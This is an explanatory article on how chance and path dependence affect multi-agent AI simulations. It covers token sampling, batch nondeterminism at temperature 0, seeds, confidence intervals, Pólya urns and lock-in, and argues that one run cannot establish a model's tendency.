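# Path dependence and chance in multi-agent AI simulations: telling a model's tendencies from the luck of one run

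## AI-agent simulations, runs and model tendencies

A multi-agent AI simulation is a computer program in which several AI agents act in one artificial world, such as a village, a market or a social network, and respond to each other's actions. The experimenter writes the rules and the starting situation but doesn't script what happens next. The agents act for anything from minutes to weeks, and then the experimenter examines the society that results.

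People run these simulations for two main reasons. Some want to study human societies. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that the simulations are mainly useful for uncovering social patterns and suggesting hypotheses about them. Others want to compare the safety of models over long periods and among other agents, as Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) did with five AI towns in *Emergence World*. Both kinds of study draw conclusions from how a whole society turned out, but the same society can turn out differently when rerun with the same setup. A reader who mistakes chance for a model's tendency may therefore judge a dangerous model safe or a harmless one dangerous.

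### What an agent consists of

Each agent consists of a language model and the software around it. A language model is a program that continues whatever text it receives. For each next word (or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every candidate, and software then picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. The agent's software writes the prompt, which is the text the model receives, with the agent's role, the rules and the present situation. Because the model itself keeps no record of past events and can only produce text, the software also stores a memory outside the model and provides tools, which are actions the model can call by name, such as walking somewhere, sending a message or casting a vote.

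An agent's memory allows earlier events in a run to affect later ones. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built Smallville, an early and much-copied simulated town of 25 agents. Each agent began with a one-paragraph biography, and the software added everything the agent perceived to a list of records in plain English. The list soon became too long for a prompt, so the software scored each record for recency, importance and relevance to the current situation. The recency score decayed by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the record was last retrieved, and the model rated each event's importance from 1 to 10 when it happened. The software scaled the three scores to the same range, added them, and put the highest-scoring records into the prompt. Each agent therefore acted on a selection of its records, and a different selection might have led to a different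 action.

### How one agent's output becomes another's input

In each turn, an agent's software assembles a prompt, and the model returns text that names an action. The program that runs the world works out the action's effect, updates the state of the world and sends a description of what happened to the agents who were in a position to notice. Their software stores the description, and some of it appears in their later prompts.

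Concordia, a library for building such worlds, makes the loop explicit. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, put a "Game Master" in charge of the world, an idea they took from tabletop role-playing games. In their notation an agent's action at time *t* is

*a*ₜ ~ *p*( · | *f*(*z*ₜ) )

Here *z*ₜ is the agent's working memory, *f* turns that memory into a prompt, *p* is the language model, and the tilde means "is a random draw from". The Game Master then uses further draws of the same kind to produce the event that follows from the action and the observations sent to the agents. So a chance choice of words in one reply can become a fact of the shared world that all the other agents respond to.

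News spread through Smallville by conversation. An agent named Sam told another, Tom, in the grocery store that he was running for mayor, and later that day Tom discussed Sam's chances with John, who had heard the news from someone else. The researchers also gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Invitations spread the same way, and five agents came. Park and colleagues point out that the party could have failed at several steps, since an agent might not act on the intention, might forget to tell others, or might forget to show up. The same program could have produced a run in which nobody came to the café.

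In a single-model world, one model generates the text for every agent, and the agents differ only in things like role, memory and location. In a mixed world, different models drive different agents. This makes it harder to attribute an agent's behavior to its own model, because its prompt fills up with other models' words, which partly shape what it does. A single-model world removes that complication, but chance can still affect how a run turns out.

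### Model, configuration and chance

A run is one execution of a simulation from start to end. The sequence of states and actions it passes through is its trajectory. The configuration is everything the experimenter fixes beforehand: the model, the prompts, the rules, the tools, the starting state and the length. An outcome, *Y*, is whatever the experimenter chooses to read off at the end, such as the number of thefts, or whether anyone is still alive. Then

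*Y* = *f*(model, configuration, chance)

The model is strictly part of the configuration, but the formula lists it separately because its contribution is the one people argue about. "Configuration" here means the rest of the setup, and "chance" means everything that can differ between two runs with the same model and configuration.

Simulations without AI can also vary by chance from run to run. *Stochastic polynomial chaos expansions to emulate stochastic simulators* (Zhu and Sudret, 2022) describes any simulator with randomness inside it as a function of the inputs the experimenter sets and hidden random variables outside the experimenter's control. Even with the inputs fixed, the output is random, and one run gives only one sample of it. To learn the distribution, meaning the possible outputs and how probable each is, the experimenter has to run the simulator repeatedly with the same inputs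 or, as Zhu and Sudret do, build a statistical model from runs at many different inputs.

*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) shows the effect of chance in eight runs of one language-model-driven search program on the same 120 tasks. The researchers fixed the seeds, the numbers that determine what a random-number generator produces, but the scores still ranged from 63.3 to 68.3 solved tasks because the model's replies varied. This spread of five tasks in 120 is modest, but the program did not simulate a society. When agents interact, an early accident can also shape everything that comes later (path dependence), so there is no reason to expect the spread to stay so small.

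A model tendency is a feature of the distribution of *Y* that a model produces over many runs of a stated configuration or range of configurations. Examples are the average number of thefts and the probability that the town dies out. The value of *Y* from a single run is not a tendency. The configuration must be stated because a model whose towns starve when food is scarce may do very well when food is plentiful.

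### A town that collapses in 30% of runs

In an invented town, one model drives twelve agents who share a food store for thirty simulated days. In 30% of runs, the store runs out, the agents fail to organise, and all twelve die. In the other 70%, all twelve survive to the end. The 30% is the model's true tendency in this configuration, which we know only because the example is made up. A real experimenter has to estimate it.

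Now somebody reports that "this model's society collapses". The sentence has at least four readings:

- It always collapses. For the 30% town this is false.
- It usually collapses. This is false too, since most runs end well.
- It collapsed once. This is true if the reporter saw it happen, and it proves that collapse is possible.
- It collapses more often than some other model's society. This may be true or false, and nothing about the 30% town alone can settle it.

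A single run supports only the third reading, but readers tend to hear one of the others.

Suppose a hundred laboratories each run the town simulation once. About thirty see everyone die, and they would be wrong to report that the model's towns usually collapse. The other seventy or so see a settled community. If they report that the model builds stable societies, they are right about the usual outcome but miss a nearly one-in-three risk of total loss, which is arguably the worse mistake in a safety evaluation. Any laboratory that claims the model's towns always end the way its own did is also wrong.

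A single run is also a poor basis for predicting the next one. With a 30% collapse rate, the chance that two independent runs end differently is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so an observer who expects the next run to repeat the last one is wrong 42% of the time. Comparing two models on one run each has the same problem. If both models have a 30% collapse rate, one town collapses while the other survives in 42% of comparisons, and this chance result looks like a difference between the models. If the second model's true rate is 10%, the riskier model does worse in 27% of comparisons, the safer model does worse in 7%, and the outcomes match in the remaining 66%.

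Simulation specialists have warned for decades against relying on a single run, even in settings much simpler than an AI town. Law (2023), in *Design and Analysis of Simulation Experiments Using Three Simple Statistical Formulas*, simulates a vehicle-licensing office with five clerks and one queue. Customers arrive at random, once a minute on average, and every rule is known. The average waits on the first five simulated days were 10.37, 2.17, 8.03, 7.93 and 1.83 minutes, so whether the office seems to need more clerks depends on which day one sees. Law's list of major pitfalls includes believing that one run gives the "answers" and comparing two systems using one run of each.

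The habit of relying on a few runs persists partly because runs cost money. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) notes that conclusions increasingly rest on a small number of runs as multi-agent simulators involving machine learning grow more expensive.

### Mean, spread and standard error

The mean is the ordinary average. In the 30% town, the mean number of survivors over many runs is 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, but no run ends with anywhere near 8.4 survivors. When outcomes fall into two separate groups, the mean describes neither, and the collapse rate is more useful.

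The variance measures how far the runs scatter around their mean. To estimate it, take each run's distance from the mean, square it, add up the squares, and divide by the number of runs minus one. Its square root is the standard deviation, *s*, which has the advantage of being in the same units as the outcome. For Law's licensing office, 25 simulated days gave a mean wait of 5.68 minutes and a variance of 7.15, so a standard deviation of about 2.7 minutes. A typical day misses the average by something like that much. (The variance here is between runs. Wu and colleagues also ask researchers to report variance, but they mean how much agents differ from one another in their behaviour, which is a separate matter.)

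More runs do not make the standard deviation shrink. The scatter is a property of the simulated system, and further runs only measure it better. What does shrink is the uncertainty about the mean. The standard error expresses it:

standard error = *s* / √*n*

where *n* is the number of independent runs. It is roughly how far the average of *n* runs tends to lie from the true mean. For the office it is 2.7 / √25, or about half a minute.

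A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated from the standard error. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and somewhat further when there are few runs. For the office, the interval is 4.58 to 6.79 minutes. The 95% describes the method. Law explains that if a hundred people each did the whole experiment independently, about 95 of their intervals would contain the true mean.

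The same formulas work for a collapse rate if each collapse counts as 1 and each survival as 0, because the mean is then the share of runs that collapsed. Say an experimenter runs the invented town 20 times and sees six collapses. The estimate is 0.30, the standard deviation 0.47, the standard error 0.105, and the 95% interval goes from about 8% to 52%. Twenty runs of a long simulation may be expensive, and the result is still consistent with a town that rarely collapses or one that collapses half the time. With 80 runs and 24 collapses, the interval narrows to about 20% to 40%. Halving the width takes four times as many runs because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

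### Why one run gives no estimate of the spread

Variance can't be estimated from a single run. The run's distance from its own mean and *n* minus one are both zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The experimenter therefore can't calculate even a wide confidence interval. Kelton (1996), in *Statistical Issues in Simulation*, calls a complete run "a sample of size one" and adds that something very different could just as well have happened.

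The thousands of messages, trades and votes in one run of an AI town provide plenty of data about that run only. Events inside a run depend on one another, so formulas that assume independence give confidence intervals that are much too narrow. Law tested this on a queue whose true average time per customer he knew was 9 minutes. He made one long run, computed a 95% confidence interval from the data inside it as if they were independent, and repeated this 500 times. Only 36 of the 500 intervals (7.2%) contained the true average.

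Kelton describes one accepted way to get more out of a single long run, in which the analyst divides the run into large batches and treats the batch averages as nearly independent observations. This suits systems that settle into a steady pattern, such as a queue that repeatedly fills and empties. It doesn't suit the 30% town, because if everyone is dead by day nine, days ten to thirty hold no information about how often such towns survive. The only way to find that out is to start new runs.

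## Where the randomness in a run comes from

Two runs of an AI town with the same model and configuration can end differently because several things usually vary between them. Software draws words at random, and the hardware adds numbers in a varying order, which affects rounding. A random-number generator may also set the starting state and the order of turns. The news the agents read may have changed since the last run, and the model itself may have changed if it runs on a company's server. Reusing the same seeds can repeat the random numbers but doesn't prevent the other differences.

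### Drawing the next word

The probabilities from which software draws each next word begin as scores. The model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, a number that the experimenter sets.

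Suppose an agent has found food, the model can choose between only two tokens, and "share" scores one point higher than "keep". At temperature 1, the agent has a 73% chance of sharing. This falls to 62% at temperature 2 and rises to 88% at 0.5. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

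Even a short run contains thousands of random draws. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated small stock markets with 15 AI traders, and six rounds of one market took 90 model calls. If each reply were 50 tokens long, that would make 4,500 draws. In most draws, one token has nearly all the probability, so chance hardly matters. In a few, two different actions are about equally likely, and the result can change the course of the run.

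The output of greedy decoding can still vary in practice, although *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it as deterministic "at least theoretically".

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text

Computers keep only a limited number of digits for most numbers. A machine that kept three would store 1,230 + 23.4 as 1,250, losing the 3.4. How much is lost depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example in which a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. When the lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

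A model's scores come from a vast number of such sums, so changing the order of addition can change the scores slightly. For language models, the lab mostly rejects the popular explanation that the order changes because chips do many additions at once and whichever finishes first goes first. When it repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, every result was identical to the last bit.

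A server groups requests from many users into a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. A single user can't see or control this. The server's routines split up the sums differently for small and large batches, so it lacks batch invariance, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) defines as the output for one request being the same regardless of which other requests share its batch.

A rounding difference becomes a different text in four steps:

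1. At some point in a reply, two tokens have almost exactly the same score.
2. The request lands in a small batch in one run and a large batch in the next. The server adds in a different order, and rounding shifts the two scores by about as much as the gap between them.
3. The runner-up becomes the top-scoring token, and greedy decoding picks it.
4. The model reads that token as part of its context when it computes the next one. The two replies now have different contexts, and their continuations can part for good.

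Thinking Machines Lab tested how often this happens by giving Qwen3-235B, a model anyone can download, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with each reply running to 1,000 tokens. The lab got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Most of the variety came from later splits, since the 992 replies that said Queens must have diverged many more times for no text to appear more than 78 times.

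The lab then rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The change made the model slower. On a smaller model, a job of 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 after the lab improved one routine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports cutting the average slowdown to about 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. In sets of 50 trials, SGLang's ordinary mode produced as many as 18 distinct outputs for one type of prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. At the time, the deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, or models spread over more than two GPUs.

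*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites earlier work that found variation at temperature 0 in final answers and generated code, not only in wording. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this variation is smaller for short answers, which have fewer tokens for it to affect, and for models whose probabilities lie close to 0 or 1. By that reasoning, it should be larger in an AI town, where agents write a great deal and often face open choices. The agents may also affect the arithmetic behind each other's replies, because requests sent at the same moment can share a batch, even on a private server. One agent's slow reply can therefore change the batch that another agent's request is processed in.

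Rounding can also change the output above temperature 0, even if the experimenter has fixed the random numbers. Suppose the generator returns 0.7311 every time, and the software picks "share" whenever that number is below the probability of "share". If rounding makes the probability 0.7312 in one run and 0.7310 in the next, the software picks "share" in the first run and a different token in the second. This should be rare. Consistent with this, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports few divergences among thousands of completions requested from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, concentrated at a small number of token positions. But a long simulation generates a great many tokens, and one different token can be enough to change the rest of the run.

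### Differences that stay hidden until a token changes

A rounding difference can exist for a long time before it changes any text. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed such differences inside a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used greedy decoding, made two slightly different, tiny random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt, and compared the results.

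At first the two texts were identical. Only the hidden states differed, the numbers the model computes before producing each token, and this difference sometimes shrank. Then at some step the model produced a different token, and the distance between the two computations jumped. About 90% of pairs followed this pattern.

The researchers also limited how many recent tokens the model could draw on. When each token could draw only on itself, the texts never diverged. With a very short span, they diverged almost immediately. With a medium span, they stayed identical, because identical new tokens filled the span and pushed the altered prompt out of it before any token had changed. With a long span, they diverged, but later. So a tiny difference can change the text only if it stays within the span until two candidates for the next token are nearly tied.

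Jaca and colleagues did not test what this means for agents. An agent's next call starts from text, so a rounding difference that changes no token in a reply should vanish when the call ends, unless the server reuses stored intermediate results. If the difference changes one token, the agent's software writes the new text into memory and the world program acts on it.

The experiment provides limited evidence because all its results on diverging texts come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and because the researchers introduced the differences themselves. They call the behavior chaotic, but the distances grew in jumps and poorly fitted the smooth exponential growth of textbook chaos. The four steps above don't depend on whether the behavior is chaotic.

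### Starting states and the order of turns

Two runs may differ before any agent acts because their starting conditions can be random. In Li and Bandyopadhyay's markets, a random draw set each trader's cash (900 to 1,100 units), shares (up to five) and mandate (one of four, such as preserving capital or trading opportunistically). Three families of small open models (Llama, Qwen and Mistral) drove five traders each. In one batch of runs, Mistral traders with the cautious mandate did nothing in all 51 chances to respond to a company announcement, while opportunistic ones traded in 26 of 41. A market that starts with more opportunistic traders by chance will probably have more trades, whatever the model's general tendency.

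Memories that agents keep from earlier runs are also part of the starting state. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that retains state is not the same test article a week later, even if nobody has declared a change to it. An experimenter who reuses last week's agents with their memories intact is therefore starting from a different configuration.

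The order of turns matters whenever an action changes what the next agent finds. The traders acted one after another, and each faced a market that earlier traders might have changed. In the invented town's shared food store, the order could determine who gets the last meal. A random number generator may also determine which agents meet, and so who hears a rumor first. Some simulations have no set order and process each action when the model's reply arrives, so the order depends on network delays, which no seed controls.

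### Live news and changing models

Some simulations let agents search the web or read current headlines. The configuration determines whether an agent can look at the news, but not what it will find, which can greatly affect what it does. Li and Bandyopadhyay wrote two versions of an announcement about the same layoffs, one plain and one with added explanation and accounts of how traders were reacting. Mistral traders placed an order in 14.0% of opportunities after the plain version and 74.7% after the other. The news found in two runs on different days could easily differ as much as those two texts.

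Hosted models can also change without notice. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "system fingerprint" with each reply to help users track such changes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* mentions that the same downloadable model has also performed differently at different providers, consistent with differences in prompt templates, serving software and how coarsely each provider rounds the model's stored numbers.

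Unlike token sampling, news and model updates affect every run made at the same time in common. Ten runs on one afternoon have access to the same headlines and probably use the same version of the model, so the spread of their results will be too small to cover what a run next month might do. If an experimenter tests one model in May and its rival in June, the difference between their results includes the effects of whatever happened in between, and more runs in the same two months would not remove those effects.

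### World, scheduling and generation seeds

"We fixed the seed" can refer to at least three kinds of seed. A world seed fixes the random parts of the starting state, such as cash, mandates or the location of food. A scheduling seed fixes the order of turns and the pairings. A generation seed fixes the random numbers that the software uses to draw tokens. A program may use one number for all three seeds or leave some of them unset.

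Li and Bandyopadhyay's first study shows why the difference matters. They recorded a seed for every run, which fixed the starting conditions and the order in which the traders acted. But their code called the model server with its default sampling settings and no generation seed. Two runs with the same seed therefore began with the same traders in the same order, but the traders could write different things from the first round on.

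Li and Bandyopadhyay wanted to compare how markets responded to different wordings of an announcement. Ideally, the two markets in each pair would have been identical up to the announcement, so that each showed what would have happened in the other if the wordings had been switched. Without a generation seed, however, they could already have diverged by then. The researchers therefore describe their pairs as matched configurations with sampling noise left in, not as exact counterfactuals.

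Four batches used the same 30 configurations and the same announcement, so the differences between them show how much noise remained. Each entry gives the number of buy and sell orders in the announcement round, out of 150 opportunities per family.

| Batch in Li and Bandyopadhyay | Mistral (buy / sell) | Qwen (buy / sell) | Llama (buy / sell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41 / 0 | 0 / 65 | 9 / 16 |
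| Second | 36 / 0 | 0 / 68 | 5 / 14 |
| Third | 41 / 0 | 0 / 68 | 15 / 12 |
| Fourth | 40 / 0 | 0 / 66 | 10 / 13 |

Mistral only bought and Qwen only sold, every time. Llama sold more than it bought in three batches and bought more than it sold in one. Anyone who had seen only the third batch might have called Llama a buyer. The direction of the first two families looks like a tendency in this configuration, whereas Llama's direction was close enough to even for sampling to reverse it. (The server software may have differed between batches as well, since the researchers recorded its version only for the fourth.)

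For their second study, Li and Bandyopadhyay set and recorded a generation seed for every model call. Separate seeds have an advantage over a single stream of random numbers for the whole run, where a reply that runs a few tokens longer uses extra numbers and shifts every later draw by every agent. With separate seeds, call 57 gets the same random numbers whatever happened in call 56. But its prompt may still be different, and the same random numbers can then produce a quite different reply, which limits what an experimenter gains by pairing runs by seed.

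SGLang's deterministic mode also supports generation seeds. LMSYS explains that the software uses the seed to compute a random-looking number for each token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the added numbers follow the right distribution, each token is picked exactly as often as under ordinary sampling, but the same prompt and seed always give the same token.

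### What an exactly repeatable run is good for

If an experimenter fixes all the seeds, uses batch-invariant arithmetic and replays stored news, the run repeats exactly. Another laboratory can then check that the published history came from the published configuration. A developer can go back to the turn where the food store began to empty and see what was in each agent's prompt. The experimenter can change one message, rerun the simulation and attribute any differences to that message, at least in that history. Restoring a saved state also becomes more reliable.

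The experimenter still has only one draw from the distribution, because deterministic runs with the same seed are copies of one history. Suppose the 30% town collapses under seed 7. A hundred runs with that seed will all collapse, giving an apparent collapse rate of 100% with a standard deviation of zero, even though the true rate is 30%.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve this. Runs can still differ, including those with groups of models, and the change also alters the configuration. The agent that shared food 73% of the time at temperature 1 now shares it every time the same choice comes up. A town of such agents may have a very different collapse rate, so a result at temperature 0 is evidence about the model at that setting.

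An experimenter can still get both repeatability and a representative sample by picking many seeds and running each one once, deterministically. Anyone can then audit any single run, and the whole set estimates the distribution of outcomes. The seeds have to be chosen before the outcomes are known, because someone who tries ten seeds in the town that collapses in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of getting at least one collapse, and could publish that run alone as a reproducible result.

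Estimating a collapse rate does not require determinism, because independent runs estimate it just as well even if they can't be repeated exactly. If model calls take up most of the budget, a 34% slowdown from deterministic mode means about 75 runs instead of 100, which is not worthwhile when a study's only aim is to estimate the rate. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

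### What a study must record

A seed in a published table is of little use unless the reader knows what it controlled. A study should record:

- **The world, scheduling and generation seeds**, with everything that each one determines. In Li and Bandyopadhyay's layoff experiment, odd seeds put the cash savings first in the announcement and even seeds put the lost capacity first. Buys made up 64.7% of orders under odd seeds and 41.3% under even ones. Because the wording followed the seed number, the researchers could not separate its effect from that of the different starting conditions.
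- **The settings of every model call**, including the temperature and the context length, which is the most text the model can take in. If a prompt exceeds it, the software may cut off some of the agent's memories.
- **The model and the system that ran it**: the exact version, the provider and any fingerprint, the serving software, the type of chip, whether the arithmetic was batch-invariant, and the dates.
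- **Every outside input**, word for word, with the time at which the agent received it.
- **All prompts and replies**, in the order in which the world program processed them.

If the world program is otherwise deterministic, an auditor can feed it the model's stored replies and rebuild the run's entire history without calling the model. This works even when nobody can make the model produce those replies again. It checks whether the program tracked the world's state correctly, but not whether the model would write the same replies again.

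A simple way to test whether the seeds work is to run one configuration twice with every seed the same and compare the two records from the beginning. If the first difference is in a prompt, then some part of the world program, such as an outside input or the order of turns, was not fixed. If the first difference is in the replies to identical prompts, the cause is the sampling or the server.

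## How early accidents become lasting outcomes

Most small differences between two runs have no lasting effect. If a different token makes an agent greet its neighbor with "hello" instead of "good morning", the rest of the run will probably be unaffected. But if it makes the agent keep food it would otherwise have shared, the neighbor may store a memory of the refusal, refuse to help a week later, and tell others why. The two runs can then stay different to the end.

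### Path dependence and ordinary noise

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, defines a path-dependent process as a random process whose long-run distribution of outcomes depends on its own history. Suppose two runs of an AI town share one configuration but differ in their first days. The town is path dependent if the probabilities of later outcomes stay different between the two runs, however long they continue. If the probabilities converge, the early difference was noise that averages out.

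Early luck in coin tosses averages out. If a fair coin's first five tosses are heads, the expected share of heads is 75% after ten tosses and 50.25% after a thousand.

The past can affect every step of a process and its effects can still average out over the long run. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) gives the example of early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat depended on who had held it before, yet in the long run each man held it about equally often. So showing that yesterday's events in a town affect today's is not enough to establish path dependence in David's sense.

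### The Pólya urn

The standard example of an accident that lasts is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same color. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the next draw is red with probability 2/3.

The possible results are easy to calculate because the order of the draws doesn't affect their probability. Page compares two orders of three reds and one blue. Three reds followed by a blue have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20, and a blue followed by three reds has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. The denominators are the same, and the numerators are the same numbers in a different order. In general, any particular order of *k* reds and *n* − *k* blues has probability

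*k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

where *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. There are *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) such orders. Multiplying the two expressions gives

P(*k* reds in *n* draws) = 1 / (*n* + 1)

After 100 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 100 therefore has the same probability, 1/101, so a run with 3 reds is as likely as a run with 50. As the number of draws grows, the red share approaches a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

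Each run nevertheless settles on a stable share. Suppose the urn holds *N* balls, of which a share *s* are red. The expected share after the next draw is (*sN* + *s*) / (*N* + 1), which equals *s*, and a single draw moves the share by less than 1/*N*. The standard deviation of the total future change in the share is √(*s*(1 − *s*) / (*N* + 1)). For an urn that is 60% red, this is about 4.9 percentage points when it holds 100 balls and 0.5 when it holds 10,000.

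An analyst who has watched one urn for 10,000 draws can predict its final share to within about one percentage point. But the final shares of different urns have a standard deviation of 29 points (1/√12). Watching one urn for longer does not reduce this spread, and it reveals little more about the process that produced the result. Most of this variation comes from the first few draws. The variance of the red share after *n* draws is *n* / (*n* + 2) of its final value, so the first draw accounts for a third of the final variance and the first ten for five-sixths.

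Page reserves the term "path dependent" for processes in which the order of past events matters. He would not apply it to this Pólya urn, because the next draw depends only on how many balls of each color came before. He calls processes like this "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path". The distinction matters when reconstructing why a run ended as it did. David's broader definition is more useful for asking whether a second run would end the same way, because early draws have lasting effects whether or not their order matters.

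### Two urns with different tendencies

The ordinary urn favors neither color. Two urns with different starting mixes can represent two models with different tendencies, with red standing for cooperation. Urn A starts with two red balls and one blue, and urn B with one red and two blue, so urn A has a real tendency toward red.

Urn A is the same as an ordinary urn whose first draw was red, so its distribution follows from the one above. In the ordinary urn, the final red share *x* is uniform. Because every order of the draws is equally likely, a run that ends with a share *x* began with a red draw with probability *x*. Selecting the runs that began with red therefore weights each final share in proportion to *x*, and the probability density (the relative likelihood of each value) is

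density for urn A = 2*x*

The factor of 2 makes the total probability equal 1. The mean is the integral of *x* × 2*x* from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. By symmetry, urn B has density 2(1 − *x*) and mean 1/3.

Comparing one run of each urn gives the wrong ranking one time in six. If two independent random numbers are each uniform between 0 and 1, both are below *x* with probability *x*², so the larger has density 2*x*, the same as urn A's final share. Likewise, the smaller of two such numbers has the same density as urn B's final share. The comparison is therefore equivalent to drawing four numbers and checking whether the larger of the first two exceeds the smaller of the last two. The ranking is wrong if urn A comes out lower, which happens only when both of its numbers are below both of urn B's. The four numbers form six possible pairs, each equally likely to be the lowest two, and only one of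 those pairs is urn A's.

The error rate stays at one in six even if each urn runs for a million draws, and only new runs reduce it. For two biased coins with the same averages, 2/3 and 1/3, a longer run is enough. If an experimenter tosses each coin 100 times, the wrong coin comes out ahead less than once in a million attempts. A comparison of two AI towns could resemble either case, and the number of actions inside each town isn't enough to tell which.

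### Chaos

Sensitivity to initial conditions is different from path dependence, although writers often confuse the two. In a system that has it, very small differences in the starting state grow into large ones, even without any randomness. One example is repeatedly replacing a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). A difference of one millionth between two starting values roughly doubles at each step, so after about 20 steps the two sequences no longer resemble each other. The exact sequence is unpredictable in practice, but from almost any starting value it has the same long-run average and spends half of its steps above 0.5. In an urn, by contrast, the long-run average differs between runs.

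Language models can behave chaotically when they process their own output. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, built a loop in which software averages the numerical representations of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking one token. The average becomes the model's next input after a fixed prompt. Jones varied the temperature and added a fixed offset to the model's internal numbers. Some settings made the loop repeat a short text forever, and others made it chaotic.

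Jones then ran each loop twice, changing only the batch layout, which changes the rounding. In the smallest model, the two runs produced different text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. A rounding difference usually shrinks in a repeating loop and grows in a chaotic one.

The same experiments also produced a lasting difference without chaos. At one setting, the loop repeated "is it is it" endlessly from one starting state and "The existence" from another. Small disturbances die out in both patterns, which is why neither turns into the other.

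The evidence applies to AI towns only by analogy, because the experiments had no agents and Jones describes ordinary text generation, in which the context grows, as a different system from this loop. If a town's conversations were chaotic, that would explain why the dialogue in two runs soon differs, but not why only one town ends in famine.

### States that a run cannot leave

An absorbing state is a state that a run cannot leave, such as the death of every agent. David points out that one absorbing state is not enough for path dependence. If a process can always reach that state and cannot stay elsewhere forever, every run eventually ends there, and chance affects only how long that takes. With two or more absorbing states, early events can determine which one a run ends in.

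Short runs can make a constant risk of collapse look like a split between two lasting outcomes. Suppose the invented town has the same risk of collapse every day. A daily risk of about 1.2% produces the 30% collapse rate over thirty days, but it destroys 97% of towns over 300 days and, given enough time, all of them. Now suppose instead that towns that survive their first two weeks learn to grow food and are safe from then on. The collapse rate is still 30% after 300 days, and the town has two lasting outcomes. Thirty-day runs can produce the same collapse rate in both cases. Only the dates of the collapses would differ, since they would be spread over the whole month in the first case and confined to the first two weeks in the second.

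A run can also enter a lasting state very late. Jones followed 384 loops that had looked chaotic in initial measurements of a few hundred steps. Of these, 65 fell into a repeating text after between 600 and 97,500 steps.

### Lock-in and its critics

Economists developed much of the theory of path dependence to explain why one technology drives out another. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, studied choices with increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. He found that small chance events can determine which technology wins, and that knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict the winner. He also found that the winner may be inferior even if everyone chooses rationally, and that ordinary policy measures cannot always shift market shares afterwards, a property called lock-in. David describes lock-in more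 generally as a system's entry into a region that it cannot leave without an outside shock or a change in its underlying structure.

The QWERTY keyboard is the most familiar example. In David's account, typists don't train on a rival layout because machines that use it are hard to find, and the machines are hard to find because nobody trains on them.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, question many supposed cases of lock-in by separating three claims. The first is that an early choice lasted without doing any harm. The second is that it proved regrettable, but only in light of knowledge nobody had at the time. The third is that it was an error people could have recognized and avoided. They argue that the first two are common, and that writers use evidence for them to make the third look plausible, although it is much harder to establish.

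They also question whether sensible people would stay in the third situation. In an example they take from Arthur's later work, the first person to adopt technology A gains 10, while the first to adopt B gains 4. B becomes the better choice once more than thirty people have adopted it, if everyone's payoff depends on the final number of users. Arthur expects the first adopter to choose A and everyone else to follow. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that people who know the payoffs and expect a large market would choose B from the start, and that an owner of B could profitably subsidize early users. (The example also contains no chance. Short-sighted adopters would choose A in every rerun, so lock-in by itself doesn't imply that a second run would end differently.)

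Their historical case is the contest between two video recorder formats, Beta and VHS, which others had cited as the victory of an inferior product. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. In 1977 RCA introduced a VHS machine that could record for four hours, twice as long as Sony's improved model. Within months VHS was outselling Beta. If this account is right, Beta had the early lead but lost to the format buyers preferred, which is roughly the opposite of an early accident that lasts.

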